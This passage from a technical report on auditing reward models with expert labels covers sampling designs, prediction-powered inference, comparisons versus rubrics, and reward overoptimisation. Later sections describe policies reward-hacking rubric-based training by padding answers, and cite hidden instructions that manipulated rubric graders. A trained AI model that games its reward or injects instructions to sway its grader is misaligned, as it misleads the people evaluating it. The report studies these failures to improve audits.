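| Small | 50% | 134 | 179 |
| **Margin of error** | | **±3.8 points** | **±3.7 points** |

Equal shares reduce the margin from 4.2 points to 3.8, which would otherwise take about 490 labels. The last column uses Neyman allocation, which assigns labels to each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. Groups with mixed results get more labels, since a few are enough where the reward model is almost always right. But the auditor has to know the standard deviations in advance, and here the method improves the margin by only a tenth of a point.

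Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared such methods in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using data people had already fully labelled. They hid the labels, let each method request some of them, and measured how far its estimate was from the result from all the labels. The data came from three preference datasets and AttributedQA, which records whether the cited evidence supports the answers of 19 question-answering systems. In the main tests, each method could see about a quarter of the labels.

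On the preference data, sampling without score groups gave a squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling proportionally from ten groups. On AttributedQA, sampling without groups more than doubled the squared error for over half the systems. The scores came from automatic judges rather than a reward model under test, and these were not expert audits, so the gains from grouping could be larger or smaller in an audit.

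Using too many groups can increase the error when labels are scarce. HelpSteer3 has four kinds of task, so ten score groups per task produced 40 groups. With 100 labels, 30 of those groups received only two labels each. Five groups per task gave a smaller error. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with five to ten groups and using fewer if the budget is very small.

### Oversampling pairs where cheap judges disagree

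An auditor can also have several language models or lay raters judge every pair, then send experts a larger share of the disputed pairs than of the others. Disputed pairs will then be overrepresented in the sample, so the auditor has to weight each label by the number of pairs it stands for.

Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, of which cheap judges dispute 2,000. The reward model is right on 55% of the disputed pairs and 80% of the others, or 75% overall. The auditor labels 200 pairs from each group. A plain average of the 400 results would be 67.5%, which is too low. Each disputed label represents 10 pairs and each undisputed label represents 40, and weighting the results accordingly gives 75%.

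This split improves the result for disputed pairs but makes the overall result less precise:

| Disputed pairs labelled | Undisputed pairs labelled | Margin overall | Margin on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (proportional) | 320 | ±4.1 points | ±10.9 points |
| 95 (best for the overall figure) | 305 | ±4.1 points | ±10.0 points |
| 200 | 200 | ±4.6 points | ±6.9 points |

The best way to divide expert labels among groups is roughly in proportion to group size, because right-or-wrong results vary almost as much at 80% accuracy as at 55%. Oversampling the groups with more varied results saves many labels only if other groups have nearly uniform results. Liu and colleagues used automatic scores to predict which groups' results would vary most and gave those groups more labels. This halved the squared error for one AttributedQA system, because five of the ten groups had no variation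 and needed hardly any labels.

For another system, the same rule raised the squared error by 72%. The automatic scores in that system's top group were close to 1, so the rule cut the group's share from 25 labels to five, but people had accepted only 77% of the group's answers. A reward model that has learned a mistake common to most of its raters would mislead an auditor in the same way, because it would give large score differences on pairs it gets wrong. A proportional sample still assigns some expert labels to the pairs that look easy.

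### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of using a cheap judge to choose pairs, an auditor can use its judgments in the estimate itself. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does this in three steps:

1. Have the cheap judge label a large number of pairs, *N*, and calculate how often the reward model matches it.
2. Have both the experts and the cheap judge label a further *n* pairs. Calculate how much more often the reward model matches the experts than the judge.
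3. Add the difference to the figure from step 1.

Let *s* be 1 when the reward model matches the expert and 0 otherwise, and let *s̃* be the same for the cheap judge. The estimate and its variance are

$$\hat\theta = \text{mean}_N(\tilde{s}) + \text{mean}_n(s - \tilde{s}), \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(s - \tilde{s})}{n}$$

For example, suppose the reward model agrees with the experts on 75% of pairs, and the cheap judge agrees with them 85% of the time whether the reward model is right or wrong. The reward model then agrees with the judge on only 67.5% of pairs. The expert labels show that this is 7.5 points too low, and adding them back gives 75%. With 400 expert labels and 10,000 cheap ones, the margin of error is 3.8 points, compared with 4.2 without the judge.

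The auditor can do better by giving the judge less weight. The best weight here is 0.58, which reduces the margin to 3.3 points, as if the auditor had bought about 670 expert labels. With the best weight, the variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1 + n/N}\right)$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between *s* and *s̃*. A judge that always chose the same answer as the reward model would save nothing, because it would mark every choice as right.

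Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, *ρ*² cannot exceed one half, so even unlimited labels from the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. This limit applies to every method that removes the judge's bias, including when the judges are crowd workers standing in for experts. The saving is usually smaller. If the judge in the example were right 75% of the time, like the reward model, 400 expert labels combined with the judge's labels would be only as informative as about 495 expert labels alone. In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues saw savings of more than half only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

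An auditor may be able to find a judge that is more accurate than the reward model. On Chinese law, Claude Opus 4.7 was about nine points more accurate than the best scalar reward model. But by the formula above, even a ten-point advantage did not double the value of the labels.

Leaving out the expert correction is risky even when the judge seems good. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge who agrees with experts 85% of the time could still overestimate or underestimate a model's accuracy by 15 points. They also prove that a judge can rank models better than itself in exactly the wrong order. This happens when every model is right on all the items the judge gets right. Any further correct answer is then on an item the judge gets wrong, so it counts as an error.

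Stratified sampling and PPI partly use the same information. After Liu and colleagues divided the data into ten score groups, the best fixed linear correction reduced squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%, even with weights calculated from the complete human labels, which an auditor would not have. Without score groups, corrections fitted to the sampled labels reduced squared error by 4% to 38% on the preference data. An auditor who has already stratified the sample can therefore usually skip the correction.

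### Does active sampling help?

Active sampling gives each item its own probability of going to an expert, then divides the item's PPI-style correction by that probability. In theory, the probability should be proportional to the typical size of the cheap judge's error on that item. That size is unknown in practice, so the method uses an estimate of the judge's uncertainty instead. A bad estimate can distort the result. If an expert checks an item that had a 1% chance of selection and finds that the judge was wrong, the correction is multiplied by 100.

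In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use survey data on a presidential candidate's approval to show that active sampling based on poor uncertainty estimates did worse than choosing people at random. They mix the active sampling probabilities with equal ones, relying less on the uncertainty estimates when they seem unreliable. The mixture did better than either method alone.

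In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran an earlier active method on post-election survey data and found that equal probabilities gave slightly narrower intervals than the method's standard half-and-half mixture. Results on three other datasets were similar. Sfyraki and Wang did not test the tuned mixture that Li and colleagues recommend, so the two papers do not directly contradict each other.

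Liu and colleagues tested a version of this active method. It beat equal-probability sampling for 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but beat proportional sampling from ten score groups for only four, so the simpler proportional method provided most of the benefit. The active method also meets its label budget only on average, and it exceeded that budget in about 48% of runs.

Another adaptive approach is to collect some labels as a pilot and use them to decide how to allocate the rest. In its original form, this did worse than allocating labels by automatic score alone for all 19 systems. Averaging the pilot-based and score-based allocations did better than using the scores alone for 17 of the systems, but in only one of eight tests on preference data.

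The adaptive methods also gave intervals that were too narrow. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. When Liu and colleagues pooled the pilot and later labels, the ordinary interval contained it in only 75% to 91% of samples, depending on the system. With the averaged allocation, the interval contained it in 88% to 94%. Suppose the reward model happens to be right on all five pilot pairs in a group. The group then looks easy, so the method assigns it few further labels, and the lucky result keeps a large weight in the average. The estimated variation is also too small. An auditor can avoid this by fixing the number of labels for each group before seeing any results.

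Two other papers report savings, with qualifications. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) splits a budget between cheap judges, expensive judges and human labels. This produced narrower intervals than single-judge methods in some settings. But the method needs a set of fully labelled items for tuning, and the reported budget leaves out the cost of those labels, which could use up much of an auditor's $12,000.

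Unell and colleagues estimate how strongly a judge's scores correlate with people's. Their method draws 20 random subsets of the data and picks the one where the judge's correlation with other language models is closest to its value on the full dataset. People then label only that subset. The method needed 32.5% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same average error. In a medical example, 25 labels gave as accurate an estimate as 50 random ones, which saves about $1,040 if each label takes five minutes and experts charge $500 an hour. The advantage was largest for very small budgets, and the method beat a random subset in only 54% of individual trials. It also beat stratified sampling, but the version tested took equal numbers from each score level without reweighting, so it was weaker than the one Liu and colleagues recommend.

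A method that estimates each model's accuracy better may still be worse for choosing between models. Allocating labels by automatic score reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but it picked the best system in 97.2% of runs, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. Picking the best system depends on the differences between systems, so errors that affect all of them equally cancel out.

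### More pairs or more experts per pair?

With 400 judgments to spend, an auditor could have one expert judge each of 400 pairs or three experts judge each of 133. For estimating how often the reward model matches an expert, one judgment per pair is better. If *r* experts judge each pair and *L* is the total number of judgments, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{r \times V_{\text{pairs}} + V_{\text{experts}}}{L}$$

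*V*<sub>pairs</sub> is the variance caused by real differences between pairs, and *V*<sub>experts</sub> is the variance between experts judging the same pair. Extra experts average out only the second kind, at the cost of sampling fewer pairs. If the reward model is right on 75% of pairs and each expert on 87%, *V*<sub>pairs</sub> is 0.103 and *V*<sub>experts</sub> is 0.113, which gives:

| Experts per pair | Pairs | Margin of error |
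|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | ±4.6 points |
| 2 | 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 3 | 133 | ±6.4 points |
| 5 | 80 | ±7.8 points |

But with only one judgment per pair, the auditor cannot measure how often experts agree, and so cannot estimate the noise ceiling. A compromise is to have one expert judge 200 pairs and two experts both judge another 100. That still uses 400 judgments and raises the margin only from 4.6 points to 5.0. The agreement estimate is rough, with a margin of about 8 points if the experts agree on 77% of the shared pairs.

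More experts per pair make sense when the auditor needs a reliable verdict on particular pairs, for example to decide whether a reward model or its raters made a specific mistake. They also make sense when new pairs are expensive. The most efficient number of experts per pair is roughly

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a new pair}}{\text{cost of a judgment}} \times \frac{V_{\text{experts}}}{V_{\text{pairs}}}}$$

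If a doctor needs an hour to write each question, at $150, and each judgment costs $30, the best number of experts per pair is about 2.3, so two would be sensible. If the questions are free, the best number is one.

The judgments should also come from many different experts. In HealthBench, differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in their marks. If the same were true of an audit's results, 400 judgments from four doctors would be only as informative about doctors in general as 118 judgments from 118 doctors. If 20 doctors made the 400 judgments, they would be as informative as about 275 judgments from 275 doctors. Recruiting and training 20 doctors costs more than recruiting and training four, but the hourly pay is the same.

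### Paying experts to stay attentive

These calculations assume that experts read the answers carefully. That is harder to ensure when an AI system suggests judgments that are nearly always right, because an expert can accept them all and seldom be wrong.

Paying experts for accuracy is an expensive way to solve this. Suppose a thorough check takes $20 worth of an expert's time and the AI is wrong on 1% of items. An expert who accepts every AI answer without checking is right 99% of the time, so checking raises the chance of earning an accuracy bonus by one percentage point. The bonus would have to be $2,000 per correct item to make checking worthwhile, and the auditor would pay it on nearly every item, mostly for answers the AI got right. If the AI were wrong on 10% of items, a $200 bonus would be enough.

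*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that this problem affects every payment rule based only on accuracy. For a fixed amount per correct item, the necessary payment grows in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. The payment may grow more slowly under more complicated rules, but it still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The proof also covers random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other experts.

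Yin and colleagues propose planting wrong suggestions in a small share of the items and paying experts a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of items contain a planted error and the expert cannot tell which ones, a bonus of $400 per correction makes it worthwhile to check each item, even if a check costs the expert $20. The bonuses cost an average of $20 per item, however accurate the AI is. The planted errors must resemble the AI's natural mistakes, or experts will learn to spot them without reading everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people corrected in the past, though an auditor may not have many.

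The theory assumes that experts weigh only money against effort. Doctors and lawyers may also care about doing the job properly, so the bonuses needed in practice could be smaller.

Experts in a blind audit see no suggestion to copy, though they may consult their own chatbot. The auditor cannot make that chatbot give wrong answers, but can include some pairs that common chatbots are known to get wrong and pay a bonus for judging them correctly. These pairs are unusually hard for AI, so including them in the reward model's accuracy estimate would distort it. Twenty such pairs would cost $600 of the $12,000 budget, plus the bonuses.

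## Should experts compare answers or mark them against rubrics?

For most audits, comparisons are the better main test. Reward models are used to rank answers, and experts can compare two answers much faster than they can mark both against a rubric. But a choice alone does not show whether a doctor rejected an answer for its dangerous dose or its clumsy wording, so experts should also flag serious errors in each answer and mark a small share of the pairs against a rubric.

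### From judgments to a test of the reward model

With comparisons, the auditor calculates the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the expert. With a rubric, the expert checks each answer separately against a list of weighted criteria and adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets. The auditor can correlate these totals with the reward model's scores or use them to rank pairs of answers.

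The two calculations can give very different impressions. Here are four answers to one question:

| Answer | Rubric total | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2.1 |
| B | 75% | 2.3 |
| C | 40% | 0.5 |
| D | 35% | 0.9 |

The reward model orders four of the six pairs correctly, or 67%, but its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the totals. It reverses only the two pairs that are five points apart. Someone who uses it to pick the best answer would get B instead of A, which is only five points better.

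An auditor should calculate the correlation separately for each question and average the results, because Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only between answers to the same question. Rubric totals are also hard to compare across questions because some rubrics are stricter than others.

Auditors also need a rule for ties. *GenRubric* (2026), which tests machine-written rubrics against expert ones, counts a pair as correct only if both rubrics put the same answer first or both produce a tie. A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so under this rule nearly every pair that the experts tied would count as an error. Auditors can leave those pairs out or report them separately.

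### A case where the expert and the rubric disagree

Suppose a parent writes that a three-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.6°C. Answer A tells the parent only to take the baby to hospital now. Answer B gives a page of sensible advice about fever but never mentions the hospital.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to go to hospital now | 10 | 10 | 0 |
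| Warns against aspirin | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Lists signs of dehydration | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Gives advice on feeding | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **26** | **10 (38%)** | **16 (62%)** |

A paediatrician would choose A, because fever at that age can be a sign of a serious infection. A reward model that also favours A counts as correct under the comparison but incorrect under the rubric.

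Here the weights are wrong. The rubric could give the hospital criterion more than 16 points, or fail any answer that doesn't meet it. But the expert's choice can be wrong too. If both answers had mentioned the hospital, and the paediatrician had chosen A for being short, the recorded choice would be the same, but the rubric marks would show that A lacked the warning about aspirin.

### How closely doctors' choices follow their own safety ratings

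In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues examined this problem using 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians chose between two answers without knowing which of 13 language models had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 or below counted as a clinically meaningful failure.

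For 5,168 comparisons with complete data, the researchers checked each choice against the same clinician's ratings. They defined two measures:

- The **safety contradiction rate** is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer has a lower rating than the rejected one.
- The **safety non-informativeness rate** is the share in which the chosen answer's rating is no higher. It includes ties as well as contradictions.

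Subtracting one from the other gives the share of ties:

| Criterion | Contradiction rate | Ties | Non-informativeness rate | Chosen answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 39.0% | 61.0% |

When the two answers' ratings differed, clinicians chose the less harmful answer about 93% of the time and the more accurate one about 97% of the time. These results support using preferences more than the paper's title suggests. Many ties may come from pairs in which both answers were safe and the clinician chose on other grounds. But two equally dangerous answers also tie, and the recorded choice then makes one of them look good. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety criterion.

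The close match may be partly artificial, because a clinician's overall impression of an answer can also affect its safety ratings (a halo effect).

The researchers also tested which features best predicted the clinicians' choices, using a measure of fit where 0 means no better than guessing. Length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588, slightly more than the 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness. All the features together scored only 0.731, so the two groups of features overlap heavily. Calling completeness a "surface" feature is questionable, since an answer that omits a warning is both less complete and less safe.

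Clinicians on a similar platform, *MedArena* (2026), cited depth and clarity more often than factual accuracy when explaining their preferences. But the platform's model rankings stayed stable after adjustment for length and formatting, so the clinicians were not simply rewarding long or tidy answers.

Elhassan and colleagues mainly emphasize their results for whole models. Clinicians most preferred GPT-OSS-120B, which failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. The paper contrasts this with 7.2% for a "more conservative model", Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that model came second in the preference ranking. Across the 12 models with published rates, preference rank and harmlessness failures are almost unrelated (rank correlation of about 0.06). One of the paper's charts gives a correlation of −0.64, which those rates do not reproduce.

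The main weakness of the model-level results is that the models did not answer the same cases. Some models were given far more image tasks, and the five with published electrocardiogram results failed on 35% to 53% of electrocardiograms. GPT-4o failed on accuracy in 35.4% of ratings and Llama 3.3 in none, but Llama had no image tasks. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using the figures to compare models. The contradiction rates are better evidence because each pair contains two answers to the same case, rated by the same clinician.

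The ratings let auditors test a reward model more strictly. A model could match most of the clinicians' choices by giving higher scores to clear, complete answers. Auditors can check whether it also scores harmful answers lower by testing it on the pairs where only one answer has a failing safety rating.

### When lawyers used both methods

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers use both methods on 30 commercial legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality, following instructions to show excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision and nuance. The lawyers alternated between methods, marking three answers against an expert-written rubric on one task and comparing three answers in pairs on the next.

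| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that favoured the higher-quality answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rubrics did badly partly because they gave answers of different quality the same points on about three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons. The people who wrote the rubrics may not have foreseen differences in nuance or strategic judgment, or may have found them hard to put into a checklist. Rubrics that captured those differences might do better.

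The comparisons have a problem too, because the higher-quality answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after the model had rewritten the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers then chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, lawyers would choose the excellent answer about 57% of the time when both are the same length.

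That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, although nobody repeated the rubric marking with the lengths reversed. So much of the advantage of comparisons over rubrics may come from length. Some of that advantage may be legitimate, since a longer legal answer can contain more useful analysis.

Comparisons were also much quicker for ordering two answers. One comparison takes about 1.9 minutes, while marking both answers against a rubric takes about 9.5. Marking becomes faster when each question has many answers and every pair must be compared. Eight answers require 28 comparisons, which take about 54 minutes, while marking all eight takes about 38. The two methods take the same time at about six answers, excluding the time to write the rubric.

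Other studies find that the method changes the result. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five art experts agreed with one another more when comparing paintings than when scoring them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) used the same seven-point scale throughout but showed raters either one answer or two. The two sets of ratings were inconsistent on 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because raters notice different qualities when they see answers side by side. Seeing them side by side can be a drawback, since *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that comparison can make language-model judges exaggerate unimportant differences in tone or style.

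### What professional rubrics offer, and what they cost

A rubric breaks a hard judgment into smaller ones and records each of them. If a reward model favours an answer with a low total, the auditor can trace the disagreement to a specific error, such as a missed deadline or a wrong calculation. Some settings require this record. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) argues that comparisons alone conflict with an examiner's duty to give reasons.

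For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 10 to 30 criteria for each. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10, and negative weights penalise faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria they reviewed. This suggests that the listed criteria are sound, but an expert can agree with every listed criterion without noticing that others are missing.

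The weights are also hard to choose. In PRBench, a "critically important" criterion is worth 8 to 10 points and a "slightly important" one up to 3, so three slightly important criteria can outweigh one that PRBench defines as necessary for an adequate answer.

Writing rubrics is expensive. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) report in *ProfBench* that professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting spent 10 to 20 hours on each of 80 tasks, including the time to write the question and mark three answers. At Mercor's stated average of $86 an hour, each task would cost $860 to $1,720, excluding reviewers. The legal benchmark *LexRubric* (2026) cost less, at about $154,000 for 872 tasks, or $177 each, with three experts working on each task.

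Language models can write rubrics more cheaply than experts, but the rubrics may be worse. On the Chinese legal benchmark, the judges benefited little from rubrics they wrote themselves. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a benchmark on which replacing machine-written criteria with expert ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%.

Experts sometimes mark the same answer differently. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91 between annotators in ProfBench but 0.59 between experts in PRBench. Many ProfBench criteria are about whether a report states a particular fact, which is probably easier to check than whether it applies the law well.

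Once a rubric exists, a language model can mark answers against it. In ProfBench, the model is given an answer and one criterion and outputs yes or no for whether the answer meets it. The judge model that Wang and colleagues chose marked the public half of the benchmark for $0.70. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.60).

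When marking is automated in an audit, experts still write the reference standard but no longer apply it. A model may also hide real disagreement between experts. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* reviews a Thai bar-exam study in which three examiners split on a point that the official grading rules did not settle. Of 26 language models, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible. The review also reports that instructions hidden in an answer manipulated rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attempts.

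### Policies that satisfy the rubric without improving

Developers also use rubrics as rewards: a language model marks the policy's answers against a rubric, and the policy is trained to raise its total score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small policy on medical questions this way. Three stronger language models then compared its answers with those of the untrained version. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% without it.

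After training, the judges' ratings on a seven-point scale rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics encouraged this imbalance, since about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something and less than 9% depended on whether its claims were correct or whether it avoided a fault. Rubric writers can't list every way an answer could mislead, even when they can list the facts a good answer should contain.

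The marking can fail too. In another run, Mahmoud and colleagues used the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the marker. Of the criteria it newly accepted as training went on, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger marker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a policy's rubric score on medical questions from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written and the training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes this to the way rubrics add up points. Easy points made up for missing decisions, as they do for answer B in the case of the feverish baby. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither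 of the physicians' criteria.

Cutting the answers by 42% left the score on the physicians' criteria unchanged, so length did not cause the low score. A different scoring rule raised it to 36.8, still well below the untrained policy's 54.1. The rule grouped related criteria, awarded points only when an answer met a whole group, and let certain faults cancel the group's points.

Both studies used language models as judges, and the medical training rubrics came from a largely automated collection. The results therefore don't show how far a policy could exploit professionally written rubrics with many negative criteria.

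An auditor can look for the same weakness without training a policy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured how editing answers to 300 clinical cases changed the rubric score. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Scoring similarly edited answers with a reward model would show whether it also gives more weight to extra detail than to the main decision.

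### A combined design

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) combined the two methods to evaluate AI-written clinical notes. Clinicians first picked the best and worst of three to five notes about a patient, then wrote a rubric. The team accepted the rubric only if an automated marker scored the best note above the worst in every repeated run. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed.

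Almost half the rubrics did not reliably reproduce the choices of the clinicians who wrote them, even though those clinicians had seen both notes and the notes were the extremes of the set. Even the rubrics that passed this test were not interchangeable. In later experiments, two clinicians' rubrics for the same patient ranked ten notes with a correlation of about 0.4 (Kendall's tau), meaning they put roughly 70% of pairs in the same order. By then most notes scored close to the maximum, so there was little difference between them to rank.

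For a reward model, a combined audit could work like this:

1. An expert compares two answers, chooses one or reports no meaningful difference, and gives a one-sentence reason.
2. The expert flags any serious error in either answer. For some pairs, a second expert who has not seen the choice does this instead, to check for a halo effect.
3. For a small share of the questions, an expert who has not seen the answers writes a rubric. It includes penalties and names the criteria that an answer must meet to pass at all. Another expert marks both answers.
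4. Where the rubric and the choice favour different answers, the panel uses the stated reason to decide whether the rubric lacks a criterion, has the wrong weights, or caught something the first expert missed.
5. The panel tests any revised rubric on new pairs.

Step 4 can also supply criteria that nobody foresaw. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) automates a similar idea, drawing new criteria from comparisons while a policy trains. If each question has many answers, quick ratings can select the leading ones for experts to compare, since *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes ratings as cheaper and comparisons as better for ordering answers of similar quality.

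If doctors charge $150 an hour, a $12,000 budget would cover comparisons of 240 pairs of answers and rubrics for 30 of those pairs. The comparisons would take 15 minutes each and cost $9,000 in total. The rubrics would cost the other $3,000, at about $75 to write each one and $25 to mark both answers against it. Thirty pairs are too few to estimate accuracy well, since the margin of error is about 15 points, but they are enough to reveal criteria that several rubrics lack.

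The auditor should report the reward model's accuracy separately for pairs in which only one answer has a serious error. If 48 of the 240 pairs are of this kind, a reward model could match the experts on 80% of all pairs and still score the seriously flawed answer higher in 20 of those 48.

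## What happens when a policy is optimised against a crowd-trained reward model?

Optimising a policy against a reward model usually improves the policy's answers at first, but their quality can later fall even as the reward model's score keeps rising (overoptimisation). An audit on a fixed set of pairs can miss this because it samples ordinary answers, while optimisation pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring ones, including any that the reward model overrates.

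### How a rare error becomes common

The simplest kind of optimisation is best-of-*n* selection, in which the policy writes *n* answers to a question and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Imagine two reward models used in this way:

- The **noisy** model's score is an answer's true quality plus random error, and the score and the quality have a correlation of 0.6.
- The **gullible** model ranks ordinary answers perfectly, but gives its highest scores to the 1% of answers that confidently recommend a dangerous drug combination.

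On random pairs of answers, the noisy model would be right about 70% of the time and the gullible one about 98%. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a dangerous answer rates −2. The selected answers would then have these average qualities:

| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one is dangerous | Noisy model's choice | Gullible model's choice |
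|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.70 | −1.63 |

The noisy model's figures exclude dangerous answers, but including them would barely change the figures. In an audit of 400 random pairs, only about eight would contain a dangerous answer, so the gullible model would look much better than the noisy one. But with 256 answers to choose from, the gullible model would pick a dangerous one 92% of the time.

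Ties can also make a good overall score misleading. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four its top score, the choice between them is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. The same judge could still agree well with people across many questions, because it separates good sets of answers from bad ones.

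*Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that language-model judges of research agents were less accurate at picking the one sound result from a set with several flawed ones than at comparing it with one flawed result at a time. Some of that drop is expected because the judge has more chances to make a mistake. If a judge is right on 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, it would rank the sound result above each of five flawed ones only 59% of the time.

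### The 2022 scaling laws

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how quality changes as optimisation increases. They needed far more human judgments than they could afford, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

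They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. For best-of-*n* selection it has a simple formula, using natural logarithms:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With *d* as the square root of this distance, the gain in gold score closely followed one formula for best-of-*n* selection and another for reinforcement learning:

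$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both, *α* describes the early gains and *β* the later losses, and both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The best-of-*n* gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that value. For example, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.3, the gain peaks at 0.83 when *n* is about 43. It is still 0.77 at *n* = 256 and reaches zero only at about *n* = 180,000. The reinforcement-learning gain peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>*α*/*β* − 1</sup> and returns to zero at *e* (about 2.7) times that value.

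Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance from the initial policy.

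Random error in the proxy's scores cannot by itself explain the later losses. If true quality and error both follow bell curves, selecting for a higher score always raises expected quality, though by less than it raises the score. For the noisy model above, each extra point of score brings only 0.36 points of quality. Gao and colleagues think the losses come mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, a reward model that has learned to favour longer answers may reward ones that are far too long.

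In these experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the initial policy had the same effect as stopping training early, though the team warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar result for a policy trained on medical rubrics, where a stronger penalty restored answer quality only once the policy had stopped learning.

Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits policies trained directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

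*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the effect of the amount of training data. It concludes that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the permitted KL distance. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, allowing the policy to move further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. More labels help only slowly. By this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by about 17%.

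### Why a "gold" reward model cannot replace experts

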